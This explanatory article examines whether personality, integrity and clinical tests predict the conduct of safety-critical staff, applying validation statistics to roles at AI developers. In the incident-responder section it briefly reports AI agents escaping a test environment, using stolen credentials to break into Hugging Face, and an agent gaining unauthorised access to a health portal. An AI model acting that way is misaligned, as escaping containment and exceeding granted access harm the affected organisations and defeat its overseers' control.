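# Whether personality and integrity tests predict the performance of safety-critical staff

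## The tests, the staff and the outcomes

Psychological screening of safety-critical staff uses questionnaires, usually with an interview and a background check, to judge whether someone is fit for work in which one person's error, neglect or deliberate act can severely harm others. Such staff include police officers, firefighters, pilots, air-traffic controllers and nuclear plant workers. The US military developed the first personality questionnaires during the First World War to screen draftees, and in 1967 a presidential commission recommended psychological testing for all police applicants. By 2007, about 98 percent of US police and sheriffs' agencies serving 25,000 or more residents screened their applicants this way, according to a Justice Department study cited in the screening manual of California POST, the state commission that sets hiring standards for police.

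Companies that develop advanced AI employ people in comparable positions, such as those who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or switch off the safeguards around it. Whether psychological tests would help such a company depends on which test it uses and what it wants to predict.

### Four kinds of test

A personality inventory is a list of statements about ordinary habits and feelings. The applicant marks how well each statement fits, a scoring key turns the answers into a total for each trait, and the examiner compares the totals with those of a reference group. Most of the research uses the Big Five traits: conscientiousness, emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism), agreeableness, extraversion and openness to experience. In *Pre-Offer Personality Testing in the Selection of Entry-Level California Peace Officers*, Berner (2010) describes highly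 conscientious people as careful planners who follow rules, work hard and persist. A made-up item for conscientiousness would be "I go back over a finished job to look for mistakes."

The HEXACO model adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, to the usual five. Lee and Ashton, in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, divide it into sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. People who score high on it feel little temptation to break rules and do not manipulate others for gain. A made-up example of a test item is "I would hand back a bonus that I knew I had not earned." The other five traits do not match the Big Five exactly. HEXACO treats a quick temper as a sign of low agreeableness, while Big Five inventories usually treat it as a sign of low emotional stability. HEXACO's "emotionality" scale also covers fear of physical danger and sentimental attachment as well as worry. An employer comparing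 two studies of "stability" should therefore check which inventory each one used.

Integrity tests have the narrower purpose of predicting dishonest or harmful conduct at work. The overt kind usually has two parts. The first covers the applicant's views on how common theft is, how harshly employers should punish it and what excuses it. The second contains questions about the applicant's own past wrongdoing. Invented examples of the two are "Most people would take equipment home if they were sure nobody would notice" and "How many times in the past year did you sign for a check you had not done?" The wording makes the purpose of these questions obvious, and OPM, the US government's personnel agency, warns in *Integrity/Honesty Tests* that applicants can often guess the answer the employer wants.

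The purpose of a personality-based integrity test is harder to spot. Its items cover dependability, thrill-seeking, hostility, trouble with authority and similar traits, and many come from ordinary personality inventories. A made-up example is "I get restless when a week goes by without a surprise," whose link to theft may not be obvious. Test developers have often kept items simply because the answers separated known offenders from other people.

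Marcus, Höft and Riediger (2006), in *Integrity Tests and the Five-Factor Model of Personality*, point out that none of the established integrity tests started from a definition of integrity, and that the best-known ones were in use before they were called integrity tests. This leaves open what the scores mean, and the paper compares two explanations. The first is that integrity tests measure one broad trait that encompasses conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. The second is that each test measures a collection of narrow traits that may have little to do with one another. For the personality-based test in the study, the data contradicted the first explanation and strongly supported the second. The evidence for the overt test pointed the same way, but much less clearly. If the second explanation is right, two applicants can get the same poor score for different reasons,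 such as hostility and love of risk, and an employer who sees only the total cannot tell which reason applies.

Clinical inventories come from psychiatry. The best known is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which dates from the 1930s. Pearson Clinical's *Defining good practice* (2026) lists the current version, the MMPI-3, among the tools for screening public safety staff in Canada. Psychologists look for scales on which the applicant scores well above a reference group, since these may point to depression, paranoia or another disorder. An invented example of an item is "I often hear voices when nobody else is in the room." A normal result doesn't show that an applicant is careful or honest, since plenty of people with no disorder are neither. The line between disorder and ordinary personality is also less sharp than these terms suggest, since California POST treats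 personality disorders as extreme and inflexible forms of normal traits. Its police evaluations covered only disorder until 2009, when it added normal traits.

### Choosing, excluding and watching

An employer can use a test to select in, which means picking the best of the acceptable candidates, or to screen out, which means rejecting those who fall below a minimum. For officers, California POST requires only screening out, and its manual warns that a finding of low risk is not a prediction of high performance.

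Berner links the choice between screening out and selecting in to the type of test. Clinical screening excludes unsuitable applicants, while ordinary personality testing often identifies the most qualified. Practice is less strict. OPM notes that employers frequently give integrity tests to large groups of applicants to screen people out, and a police force could reject only the very lowest scorers on conscientiousness. The evidence for a test needs to fit how it is used. For example, if very careless people caused many errors but moderately and extremely careful people did equally well, a test of carefulness would be useful for screening people out but useless for ranking those who remain.

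The two uses also differ in how much harm a mistake does. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a committee report on laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, discusses this most fully. A manager with many qualified applicants may accept turning away some good ones by mistake. Senior research posts have few qualified applicants, and a replacement may not exist. Rejecting a false positive, meaning a person whom the test flags but who would have done no harm, is then damaging to the employer as well as unfair to the applicant.

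Testing before hiring is also limited because people and their circumstances change. Writing after the FBI had concluded that Bruce Ivins, a longtime employee of a US Army laboratory, carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, the committee noted that the culprits in several major American espionage and terrorism cases had already passed their screening. Police psychologists in the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP) ratified its *Preemployment Psychological Evaluation Guidelines* (2014), under which a finding of suitability normally lapses within a year if the agency has not acted on it.

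Observation after hiring uses different evidence, namely what a person does and what colleagues notice. The committee found this promising because insiders (people with authorised access who could misuse it) rarely act on impulse, and most give some sign beforehand, though untrained colleagues are likely to miss it. This finding rests largely on case studies, in which investigators look back from a known crime. Such studies show that warning signs often preceded the crime, but not how many harmless employees display the same signs.

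Employers that adopt a test can easily make the mistake of monitoring their staff less. The committee repeats a warning from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology about a hypothetical firm that introduces an integrity test and feels safe enough to drop its video surveillance. Theft at the firm may then rise.

### Five outcomes

Whether a test works depends on the outcome, meaning the later behaviour it is meant to predict. Five outcomes matter for safety-critical roles, but people often conflate them when discussing vetting. A nuclear plant operator can serve as the example for all five.

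| Outcome | What it means for a plant operator | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job performance | Keeps accurate logs and completes routine checks, month after month | Supervisors' ratings |
| Safe conduct | Follows the isolation procedure before a repair; reports near misses | Observed behaviour, accident and injury records |
| Performance under pressure | Works out the cause of an unexpected alarm within minutes | Simulator exercises |
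| Ordinary misconduct | Takes tools home, skips shifts, signs for checks nobody made | Disciplinary records, anonymous admissions |
| Rare deliberate betrayal | Sabotages a pump or passes plans to an outsider | Histories of individual cases |

These outcomes are partly related. People who commit one kind of misconduct are more likely to commit another, and those who commit many kinds seldom perform well. A test that predicts one outcome may therefore predict related ones, but only a study of those outcomes can show whether it does. *Revisiting predictor-criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on the design of selection systems, identifies the fit between what a test measures and the particular outcome as a key factor, and treats technical performance and misconduct as separate outcomes to predict.

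Counterproductive behaviour, the usual research term for misconduct at work, covers a wide range of acts. QIC-WD's *Integrity Tests*, a research summary for child welfare agencies, lists theft, safety violations, leaks of confidential information, falsified records, quarrels, lateness and absence as examples. Sackett, an industrial psychologist who has reviewed this research since the 1980s, reports that integrity tests predict some of these, such as absence, better than others, such as theft. A fairly good average result for misconduct as a whole may therefore mostly reflect how well the tests predict absence. An employer worried about leaks needs to know how many of the underlying studies counted them.

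A supervisor's annual rating reflects typical performance, which is how someone works day to day. An emergency calls for maximum performance, which is what a person can do when they know they must exert themselves, and it adds fear and haste. Most operators go through a year without a real emergency, so the rating contains almost no information about how they would handle one. The same trait may even help in an emergency and hurt in routine work. People who score low on Lee and Ashton's emotionality scale worry little, and the prospect of physical harm does not deter them. That could well be an advantage in an emergency but a drawback during routine work, when a little worry makes people check a valve twice.

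Deliberate betrayal is the outcome the evidence covers least. In 2003 an earlier National Research Council committee found no literature connecting integrity test scores with the kinds of misconduct that matter in national security, and the 2009 committee repeated the finding. The 2009 committee doubted that a test which predicts theft would also predict betrayal, though it took seriously the argument that betrayal is theft on a larger scale. Someone who would help an outsider steal laboratory equipment might still refuse to take a pathogen once the terrorist purpose was obvious.

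Evidence about spies' motives supports the doubt. The committee cites an analysis of about 170 Americans who committed espionage between 1947 and 2007. Money was the sole motive for 47 percent of those who began before 1980, 74 percent of those who began in the 1980s, and only 7 percent of those who began from 1990 onwards. Divided loyalties were the sole motive for 57 percent of this last group, compared with less than 20 percent earlier. The last group is so small that 7 percent is one person, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, a questionnaire about attitudes to pilfering was not designed to identify someone who spies out of conviction. A clinical inventory would probably be no better at identifying people who might commit ideological violence, since studies of imprisoned terrorists have found mental illness to be no more common among them than in the general population.

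### What a correlation means

Researchers measure how well a test predicts an outcome by the correlation, *r*, between test scores and that outcome. In personnel selection, this correlation is called the validity coefficient. A coefficient of 0 means the scores do not help predict the outcome, and 1 means they predict it exactly.

If both sets of scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, *r* converts into a chance. A person who scores above average on the test has a probability of

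50% + arcsin(*r*)/π

of being an above-average performer, where arcsin(*r*) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is *r*, and the second term is a fraction to convert into a percentage. This gives about 56% for *r* = .19, 60% for *r* = .31 and 64% for *r* = .42, where a coin toss would give 50%. Reaching 75% takes an *r* of about .71.

The formula comes from geometry. Each person's performance is modelled as a mixture of the test score, with weight *r*, and everything the test misses, with weight √(1 − *r*²). If people are plotted with the test score on one axis and "everything else" on the other, the points form a round cloud because the two are unrelated. The share of people inside any wedge drawn from the centre therefore depends only on the wedge's angle. Above-average scorers fill half the circle, an angle of π. Those who also perform above average fill an angle of π/2 + arcsin(*r*),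 and dividing the second angle by the first gives the formula. East Carolina University's statistics handout *CL* applies it to the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at .40 in a classic data set, so a taller-than-average father has a 63% chance of having a taller-than-average son.

Many writers instead square the correlation and report the "variance explained". An *r* of .31 then becomes less than 10 percent, which sounds negligible. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, use a coin game to show why this is misleading. A player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever land heads up. The nickel's result correlates with the total winnings at .45 and the dime's at .89, which is the right ratio because a dime is worth twice as much. Squaring the correlations gives 20 and 80 percent, which wrongly suggests that the dime is worth four times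 as much. Funder and Ozer put the effect of drugs such as ibuprofen on pain at *r* = .14. They regard .30 as large for psychology, and warn that a reported .40 or more is likely to be a gross overestimate.

A test can correlate usefully with job performance and still predict very little about one person. *What Correlations Mean for Individual People* (Mõttus, 2022) takes an *r* of .25 between conscientiousness and job performance and sorts people into thirds on each. Of the applicants in the top third for conscientiousness, 44% are in the top third for performance, 33% in the middle and 24% at the bottom. An employer who hired only from the top third for conscientiousness would turn away 56% of the top third of performers. Mõttus concludes that a statement such as "this person is conscientious and so is likely to perform highly" is usually wrong.

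Both views follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose a test's scores correlate with job performance at *r* = .31, and an employer hires the top-scoring third of a large pool. The average hire will perform about a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the average applicant, or better than roughly 63 percent of the pool. Over a thousand hires, that is a substantial gain for the price of a questionnaire. But the hires' performance will still vary more than 95 percent as widely as the whole pool's. A company filling three critical posts makes too few hires to rely on the average, and it most needs to know whether one of the three will fail badly.

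Published coefficients also need some care. Researchers can follow only the applicants an employer hired, so reviewers usually adjust the coefficients upwards to compensate. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note that their work a year earlier found flaws in how past reviews made this adjustment, and that the revised estimates often differed greatly from the old ones.

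The conversion into chances also assumes that everyone shows the outcome to some degree, as they do with job performance. This assumption does not hold for sabotage, which almost nobody commits. When an act is this rare, the proportion of flagged people who would have done harm depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the group who would commit the act if the employer screened nobody.

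## Listing what each role at an AI developer requires

The job determines which of the five outcomes an employer should try to predict. Personnel psychologists settle this with a job analysis, which OPM's *Assessment and Selection* makes the first step of any assessment. People who do or supervise the job list its tasks and the competencies (knowledge, skills and habits) behind good work, and rate both for importance. They then rate how much each competency matters to each task. OPM's *Job Analysis Checklist* tells them to remove any competency that no task needs. This step is useful to an employer considering a personality test, because "trustworthy" and "resilient" appear on almost every list and should stay only if someone can name a task that would be done worse without them.

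Importance ratings can mislead in safety-critical work. Suppose an engineer reviews code every day and copies a model's weights to a new data centre twice a year. Copying the weights would rank below code review by time spent but above it by the harm a mistake would do. DCI Consulting's *The Purpose and Importance of Job Analysis Research* lists difficulty, frequency, time spent and consequences of error as possible grounds for calling a behaviour critical. Consequences of error should count most where one error can do great harm.

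Analysts find out which behaviour prevents the error by collecting critical incidents, which are accounts of times when someone did the job notably well or badly. The psychologist John Flanagan published the method in 1954. The Association for Psychological Science's *John Clemans Flanagan* describes how his institute used it for the US board that examines doctors, which no longer trusted its own bedside examination. The institute found that nobody had defined clinical competence precisely, so it collected several thousand reports of effective and ineffective practice from senior physicians and designed a new test around them. An AI developer can't collect as many incidents, because the jobs are new and few people hold them. It would have to draw on near misses, exercises and other companies' incidents.

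American employers also have a legal reason to describe behaviour rather than character. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), a job analysis should focus on observable work behaviour, and an employer cannot defend a personality test by its content alone. Unlike a typing test, which samples the work itself, a questionnaire about frankness does not sample reporting bad news to a superior, so the employer needs evidence that the scores correlate with the conduct. The Guidelines may not last much longer. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the federal agency enforcing employment discrimination law sent a repeal of most of its version of the Guidelines, which applies to private employers, for White House review in October 2026. OPM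 (2026) dropped the Guidelines from federal hiring rules that summer but kept the requirement of a sound job analysis.

A first attempt at the analysis for four roles at an AI developer might look like this.

| Role | Error that matters most | Behaviour that prevents it | Main outcome | How to observe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with access to model weights | Copies weights outside the protected systems, for convenience or for gain | Uses the approved route even when it is slow; gets a second person's approval | Safe conduct; rare deliberate betrayal | Access logs; mock requests from a false "manager" |
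| On-call incident responder | Leaves a dangerous system running, or destroys evidence while stopping it | Contains the problem first, records each step, calls for help early | Performance under pressure | Timed exercises |
| Evaluator who tests models before release | Softens or omits an unwelcome result | Puts the result in writing and stands by it until someone gives a technical reason to change it | Safe conduct | Trials with planted faults; comparison of drafts with final reports |
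| Executive who decides on release | Releases a model despite evidence of danger | Sets conditions in advance and keeps to them; seeks out contrary evidence | Safe conduct; steady job performance | Decision records that outsiders review |

No single profile suits all four roles. The engineer should wait for permission, while the responder may have to act before anyone can give it. The company wants the engineer to follow a tiresome rule until someone changes it, but wants the evaluator to object when everyone else would like to move on. A company-wide pass mark for "follows instructions" might therefore help with the first role and do harm in the third. On a small team, the engineer with access to the weights may also be on call. For someone in both jobs, setting a minimum score for each seems more sensible than looking for a very high score on either.

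### The engineer with access to model weights

Much of the risk in this role may come from shortcuts, such as moving weights to a less protected machine because the approved transfer takes all night. Shortcuts leave traces in access logs and probably happen often enough that a company could study whether a test predicts them. Deliberate theft is the greater fear, but most companies will have no case of their own to study.

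In the best-known recent case, which did not involve weights, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on a charge of trying to intercept conversations. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the criminal complaint describes a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. He pleaded not guilty in November (Вести.ru, 2026, citing CNBC). If the charge is true, he deliberately betrayed his employer.

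An ordinary background check might well have cleared the engineer. The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* mentions a LinkedIn profile listing MIT, Berkeley, Meta and Microsoft, though Reuters could not verify it. He worked on a product team, and OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. Screening only people with access to the weights could have missed him, so the list of critical roles should also cover people who can get near sensitive conversations. The alleged warning signs all came after he was hired, and one of them, looking up meeting rooms, is something many honest employees do. The FBI says he spent about a month asking an AI assistant about meeting rooms and their calendars, and cameras showed him near the conference room nearly a dozen times in September.

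An earlier case at Google shows that a hiring test can be years old by the time it matters. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports prosecutors' 2024 allegations that an engineer who joined in 2019 began taking secrets about three years later and uploaded more than 500 files while secretly working for two start-ups in China. Prosecutors also said that a colleague scanned his badge three times to make him appear to be at work. That would be ordinary misconduct, but it allegedly happened in the same week that an investigator confronted him about the uploads, which would have been far too late to warn of the theft.

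### What AI developers do about insiders now

The measures that AI developers have described mostly restrict employees' access and monitor for misuse. When Anthropic put stricter protections around its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls. One required two people to authorise access to the weights, and another limited how much data could leave its secure systems. But its safety policy at the time did not require these protections to withstand "sophisticated insiders", a term that covered people with lasting access to systems that process the weights, such as the engineer in the table.

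If a second person must approve each request for access to the model weights, the company depends less on a test to identify potential thieves. If one engineer in 10,000 were willing to steal the weights, and the company paired engineers at random, both members would be willing in only one of every 100 million pairs. Real pairs are less safe because a thief can choose the partner, and a tired colleague may approve a request without reading it. Even so, no questionnaire is likely to reduce the risk nearly as much.

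OpenAI has been less specific. After the October arrest, it said that its security programme covers threats ranging from insiders to nation states (statement reproduced in Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail*, 2026). The conference room had no security camera when someone planted the recorder, which a specialist team found while searching the room for surveillance equipment. The company then restricted the engineer's access in stages and coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disturbing the investigation.

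Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reports that OpenAI advertised in early 2024 for an "insider risk investigator" to analyse unusual activity and promote a secure culture. The company's job advertisements have also told applicants to expect background checks. Neither Anthropic's description of its controls nor OpenAI's statement mentions personality or integrity tests.

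### The on-call incident responder

The responder's hardest task is handling an emergency that comes without warning. For example, in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In such a case, the responder has to work out what is happening, decide what to shut down and preserve the records investigators will need. Exercises are the obvious way to observe how well people do this, because real emergencies differ too much from one another to compare people fairly.

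Incident response includes notifying victims, but how quickly they are notified is a poor measure of the responder. A responder may raise the alarm within minutes and then wait weeks while lawyers and managers settle the wording. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports a complaint by Australia's prime minister that OpenAI took far too long to tell the government about an agent's unauthorised access to a health statistics portal. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving unauthorised access, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). An employer can better assess the responder by timing the first internal report. Any delay after that reflects the safe conduct of whoever controls the announcement.

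### The evaluator who must report unwelcome results

Evaluators test whether a model is dangerous, and they will eventually find something their employer would rather not hear. Good performance then means disagreeing with people who have more power, so agreeableness, an asset in most teams, may be a handicap. *Voice and Cooperative Behavior as Contrasting Forms of Contextual Performance* (LePine and Van Dyne, 2001) reports a laboratory study in which more agreeable people cooperated more but were less likely to suggest changes. This result is only suggestive, because people in a laboratory risk little by speaking up, whereas an evaluator may be risking a career. It is still a good reason not to reward agreeableness when hiring for this role.

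Integrity tests that count trouble with authority against an applicant carry a similar risk. An applicant who fought a previous employer over a suppressed safety finding might fail by answering truthfully, while one who had kept quiet about the finding would pass.

The employer's own records can contain the same bias. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI denies this. It said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant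 breach of trust’*, that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that its investigation had found more than the researchers' open letter described, but it did not say what.

OpenAI describes these cases as ordinary misconduct. The researchers say at least some of the same acts were safe conduct, and the public evidence does not show who is right. Either way, a personnel file will record three dismissals for breaking the rules. If a company checks its test against such files, and some of the dismissals were really punishment for dissent, the test will look more accurate the better it is at excluding dissenters. The company should have someone outside the evaluator's chain of command decide which cases count as misconduct before it compares them with test scores.

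Resignations raise the same problem in a milder form. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Later that month David Robinson, a key figure in OpenAI's safety team, quit and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's optimism had made things dangerous. If the warnings were sound, the resignations are closest to safe conduct among the five outcomes, because safe conduct includes reporting hazards. Even if they were not, resigning over safety is neither misconduct nor betrayal. But employers often judge hiring methods by how long recruits stay, and by that measure both departures would count as failures.

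Willingness to speak up depends on the workplace as well as the person. A speaker in the National Academies' *Personnel Selection in the Pattern Evidence Domain of Forensic Science* (2017) explains that a job analysis should cover the social setting of the work. For an evaluator, this includes who decides their pay and promotion. The three researchers said they feared that the handling of their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement at OpenAI. If they are right, equally outspoken people hired next year could voice less disagreement. A developer could observe this behaviour directly by giving evaluators a model with a planted fault, telling them that a manager hopes for a clean result, and checking whether the fault appears in the final report.

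### The executive who decides on release

An executive who approves a dangerous release can undo the care everyone else has taken, yet companies usually screen only staff well below this level. The reasons seem practical. Testing programmes developed around large intakes of junior applicants, as in policing. Founders never applied for their jobs, and a psychologist employed by the company would be assessing the people who control its payroll. The Guidelines cover promotion as well as hiring, so the law is not the obstacle.

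A single company would also have too few executives to learn much from comparing their test scores with their performance. With eight executives, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than .7, positive or negative, about one time in twenty.

One alternative is to interview people about their past decisions. *Identifying competencies with behavioral event interviews* (McClelland, 1998) describes using a version of Flanagan's method with executives. The interviewer asks for detailed accounts of specific episodes at work, and the analyst looks for what distinguishes outstanding executives from typical ones. For safety purposes, the weakness is in how companies decide who is outstanding. They tend to judge executives by business results, so one who delayed a profitable product because of a doubtful test result may not qualify.

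The decisions themselves are better evidence, but there are few of them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because it was unreliable and frequently ignored instructions. This looks like safe conduct, but because OpenAI launched a different model instead, an outsider cannot easily tell how much it lost by cancelling or how hard anyone had argued against the decision. A board could make such decisions easier to judge by requiring executives to write down the conditions for a release before the test results arrive, and by having someone other than the executives log every exception they make afterwards.

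## Checking whether a test predicts what it claims to

Once a company knows which behaviour it wants to predict, it can check a test by giving it to applicants and correlating their scores with how those it hires later behave. Psychologists call this a validation study. Small mistakes in the design can make a worthless test look useful or a useful one look worthless.

### A validation study step by step

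Suppose a company hires engineers to handle model weights and wants to know whether a conscientiousness questionnaire predicts who will stick to the approved transfer route even when it is slow. The company first chooses an outcome measure, such as the number of departures from the route per hundred transfers in an engineer's first 18 months, and records that choice before anyone sees a score. If it tried ten unrelated measures and reported the one that best matched the scores, a worthless test would have about a 40 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result.

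When an outcome depends on a supervisor's judgement, the supervisor shouldn't know the test scores, because one who knows that a recruit scored badly may look harder for mistakes. Having two supervisors rate the same people independently also helps, since how much they disagree shows how noisy the ratings are.

The company then tests applicants while they are still hoping to get the job. If they know that the score won't count, they have less reason to polish their answers, so the study no longer reflects real hiring. But telling them that an unused score counts would be a lie. One compromise is to set a very low passing score, so that the test does count but excludes almost nobody.

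Apart from that minimum, the company locks the scores away and hires as it did before. Nobody knows yet whether a low score means anything, and the company's other safeguards still apply, so hiring low scorers for a critical role is less reckless than it may seem. Using the test straight away would also spoil the study. If the company hired only the top-scoring half of its applicants, the recruits' scores would vary 40 percent less than the applicants', and a correlation of .20 in the whole pool would shrink to about .12.

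The company may then have to wait a year or more, and it should record why people leave during that time. A list of staff still employed after 18 months would omit an engineer dismissed after four months for copying model weights to a laptop, which is the kind of case the company wants to predict.

Once the company has the outcomes, it correlates them with the scores, then repeats the study on a new group. Repeating the study matters most when the test's developer chose the items by looking at which answers went with good outcomes. If a developer tries out 100 items on 100 people and none of the items is related to the outcome, about five will still show a statistically significant correlation with it by chance. A test made up of those five items would correlate with the outcome at nearly .5 in the same group but at about zero in a new one.

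Finally, the company should ask what the test adds to the methods it already uses, which psychologists call incremental validity. If two methods correlate with the outcome at *r*₁ and *r*₂, and with each other at *r*₁₂, the best weighted combination of them correlates with the outcome at *R*, where

*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an average correlation with job performance of .42 for structured interviews, which ask every applicant the same questions, and .19 for conscientiousness. If the two measures were uncorrelated, combining them would give a correlation of .46. If they correlated at .37, the highest figure the paper cites for a group of methods that includes both, combining them would give only .42, and the conscientiousness test would add almost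 nothing. Similarly, a test that predicts who will take shortcuts is of little use to a company whose systems already block those shortcuts.

### Studies of applicants and studies of current staff

Few published studies follow all these steps. Researchers usually run concurrent studies, in which they test people already in the job and compare their scores with their present performance. A predictive study follows applicants over time, as in the example above. Sackett and colleagues report that concurrent studies make up between 74 and 98 percent of the studies in each of seven bodies of research on hiring methods. Concurrent studies are popular because they are cheap and can produce a result within weeks.

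Although a concurrent study is quick, it can't show what happens when applicants exaggerate their virtues, because current staff have secure jobs and little reason to do so. The job may also have shaped the trait. An engineer who has spent five years under strict procedures may have become more careful because of them, in which case the score is partly a result of the work and can't be said to have predicted it. For safety-critical roles, the worst gap is probably the absence of people who have left. If a company has dismissed everyone who committed a serious breach, a study of its current staff includes none of the people the company most wanted to identify.

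Predictive studies have weaknesses too. They contain no outcomes for the applicants whom the employer rejected, and the job may change before the researchers measure performance. Some researchers also call a study predictive when they test current staff and measure performance later, although those staff had no more reason to impress anyone than the staff in a concurrent study. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, admit to having used the word loosely themselves. To judge how much hiring has narrowed the range of scores, they consider it crucial to know whether the employer used the test to choose its staff.

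Conscientiousness is probably the most studied trait in hiring, but research on it rarely resembles real hiring. In *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection*, Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm (2022) searched for journal articles from 1980 to 2020 that compared questionnaire scores with supervisors' ratings of overall performance. They found 102 samples with 23,305 people, but only about 12 percent of the studies tested real applicants and measured their performance later.

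The average correlation was .18 in concurrent studies and .15 in predictive ones. It was .18 for current staff and .14 for applicants. Neither difference was statistically significant, but only ten of the samples consisted of applicants, so a real difference of this size could easily have gone undetected. It would matter little in practice, because the correlation is so low in both groups. An above-average scorer has a 56 percent chance of being an above-average performer if the correlation is .18, and a 54 percent chance if it is .14.

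A more direct comparison gives some support to concurrent studies. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) compared about 5,800 existing and applicant consumers at two large financial institutions, using the same questionnaire and outcome for both groups. The correlations between questionnaire and outcome did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the applicants showed signs of trying to make a good impression. Because the participants were consumers, not job applicants, the result is only indirect evidence about hiring.

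### Correcting for noisy ratings and narrowed scores

A study's correlation is usually lower than the one the employer wants to know, because supervisors' ratings contain noise and recruits often vary less than applicants do. Researchers can correct for both. In a 1993 review of integrity tests, which a later review contradicts, predictive studies of applicants found an average correlation of .25 with job performance.

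The correction for noise starts from how well two supervisors agree about the same worker. In this review, their ratings correlated at .52. If each rating correlates with the worker's true performance at some value *c*, and the two supervisors' errors are unrelated, then the ratings correlate with each other at *c*². So *c* is √.52, or .72. The observed correlation is the test's correlation with true performance multiplied by *c*, and dividing by *c* recovers it:

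.25 / √.52 = .35

This correction is larger when the ratings are less reliable, so a publisher can make its test look better by assuming very noisy ratings. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and found overall agreement of .65, which is higher than earlier reviews had found. With that figure, a correlation of .25 becomes .31 instead of .35. Agreement was lower for managers (.57) than for other staff (.68), and the paper advises employers to use a figure for the specific job or workplace rather than a general average.

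The other correction deals with range restriction, which is the narrowing of scores when researchers can study only the people an employer selected. It needs a ratio, *U*, which is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among recruits. If *r* is the correlation among recruits, the correlation among all applicants is

*rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

This follows from the same two weights as the conversion into chances, *r* for the test score and √(1 − *r*²) for everything else. Among all applicants, the scores spread *U* times as widely, so their contribution grows to *rU* while everything else stays the same. The total spread is then √(*r*²*U*² + 1 − *r*²), and dividing *rU* by it gives the formula. In the example, *U* is 1.23 and *r* is .347 before rounding:

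.347 × 1.23 / √(1 + .347² × (1.23² − 1)) = .41

The formula assumes that an extra point on the test makes the same difference at the bottom of the scale as at the top. An employer can't check this for applicants it never hired. The formula also assumes that the employer selected people by test score alone, which few employers do. If they selected on something else related to the trait, they narrowed the range of the trait but not the random error in the scores, so the observed spread of scores understates how much the trait has narrowed. Sackett and colleagues allow for this and arrive at .44.

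Together, the two corrections raise the estimated correlation from .25 to at least .41. The estimated probability that an above-average scorer will perform above average rises from 58 to 63 percent. The corrections also widen the margin of error. In a study of 100 people, an observed correlation of .25 is compatible with true values from about .06 to .43. After both corrections, the range is about .10 to .67.

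### The dispute over range restriction

To calculate *U*, a reviewer needs to know how widely applicants' scores varied. Concurrent studies lack this information because they include no applicants, so reviewers took *U* from the few studies that reported it and applied it to all the others. Sackett and colleagues argue that this practice inflated estimates across the field for decades, and admit that they used the old methods themselves and taught them to their students.

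One of their examples is a 2003 review of cognitive ability tests in Europe. The reviewers found 120 studies but had a value of *U* for only 20, and about half of those values were guesses based on the share of applicants hired. They applied the average value, 1.61, to every study and also corrected for noisy ratings, which raised the average correlation from .29 to .62. But 78 percent of the studies had tested current staff, whose range of scores had probably narrowed much less. Sackett and colleagues put the average correlation at .40.

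They expect little narrowing in such studies because the employer had hired the staff by some other method. Suppose a company hires half its applicants on the basis of an interview, and interview scores correlate with the test at .50. The standard deviation of interview scores falls from 1 to .60 among recruits, but the standard deviation of test scores falls only to

√(1 − .50² × (1 − .60²)) = .92

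Because the formula squares the correlation, a correlation of .50 means that the test scores lose only a quarter as much of their variance as the interview scores do. Sackett and colleagues found no common hiring methods that correlate with each other at much more than .50, so they conclude that the right correction for a concurrent study is usually below 10 percent. They recommend making no correction for range restriction when reviewers don't know how widely applicants' scores varied. Their revised estimates for many hiring methods were .10 to .20 lower than the old ones.

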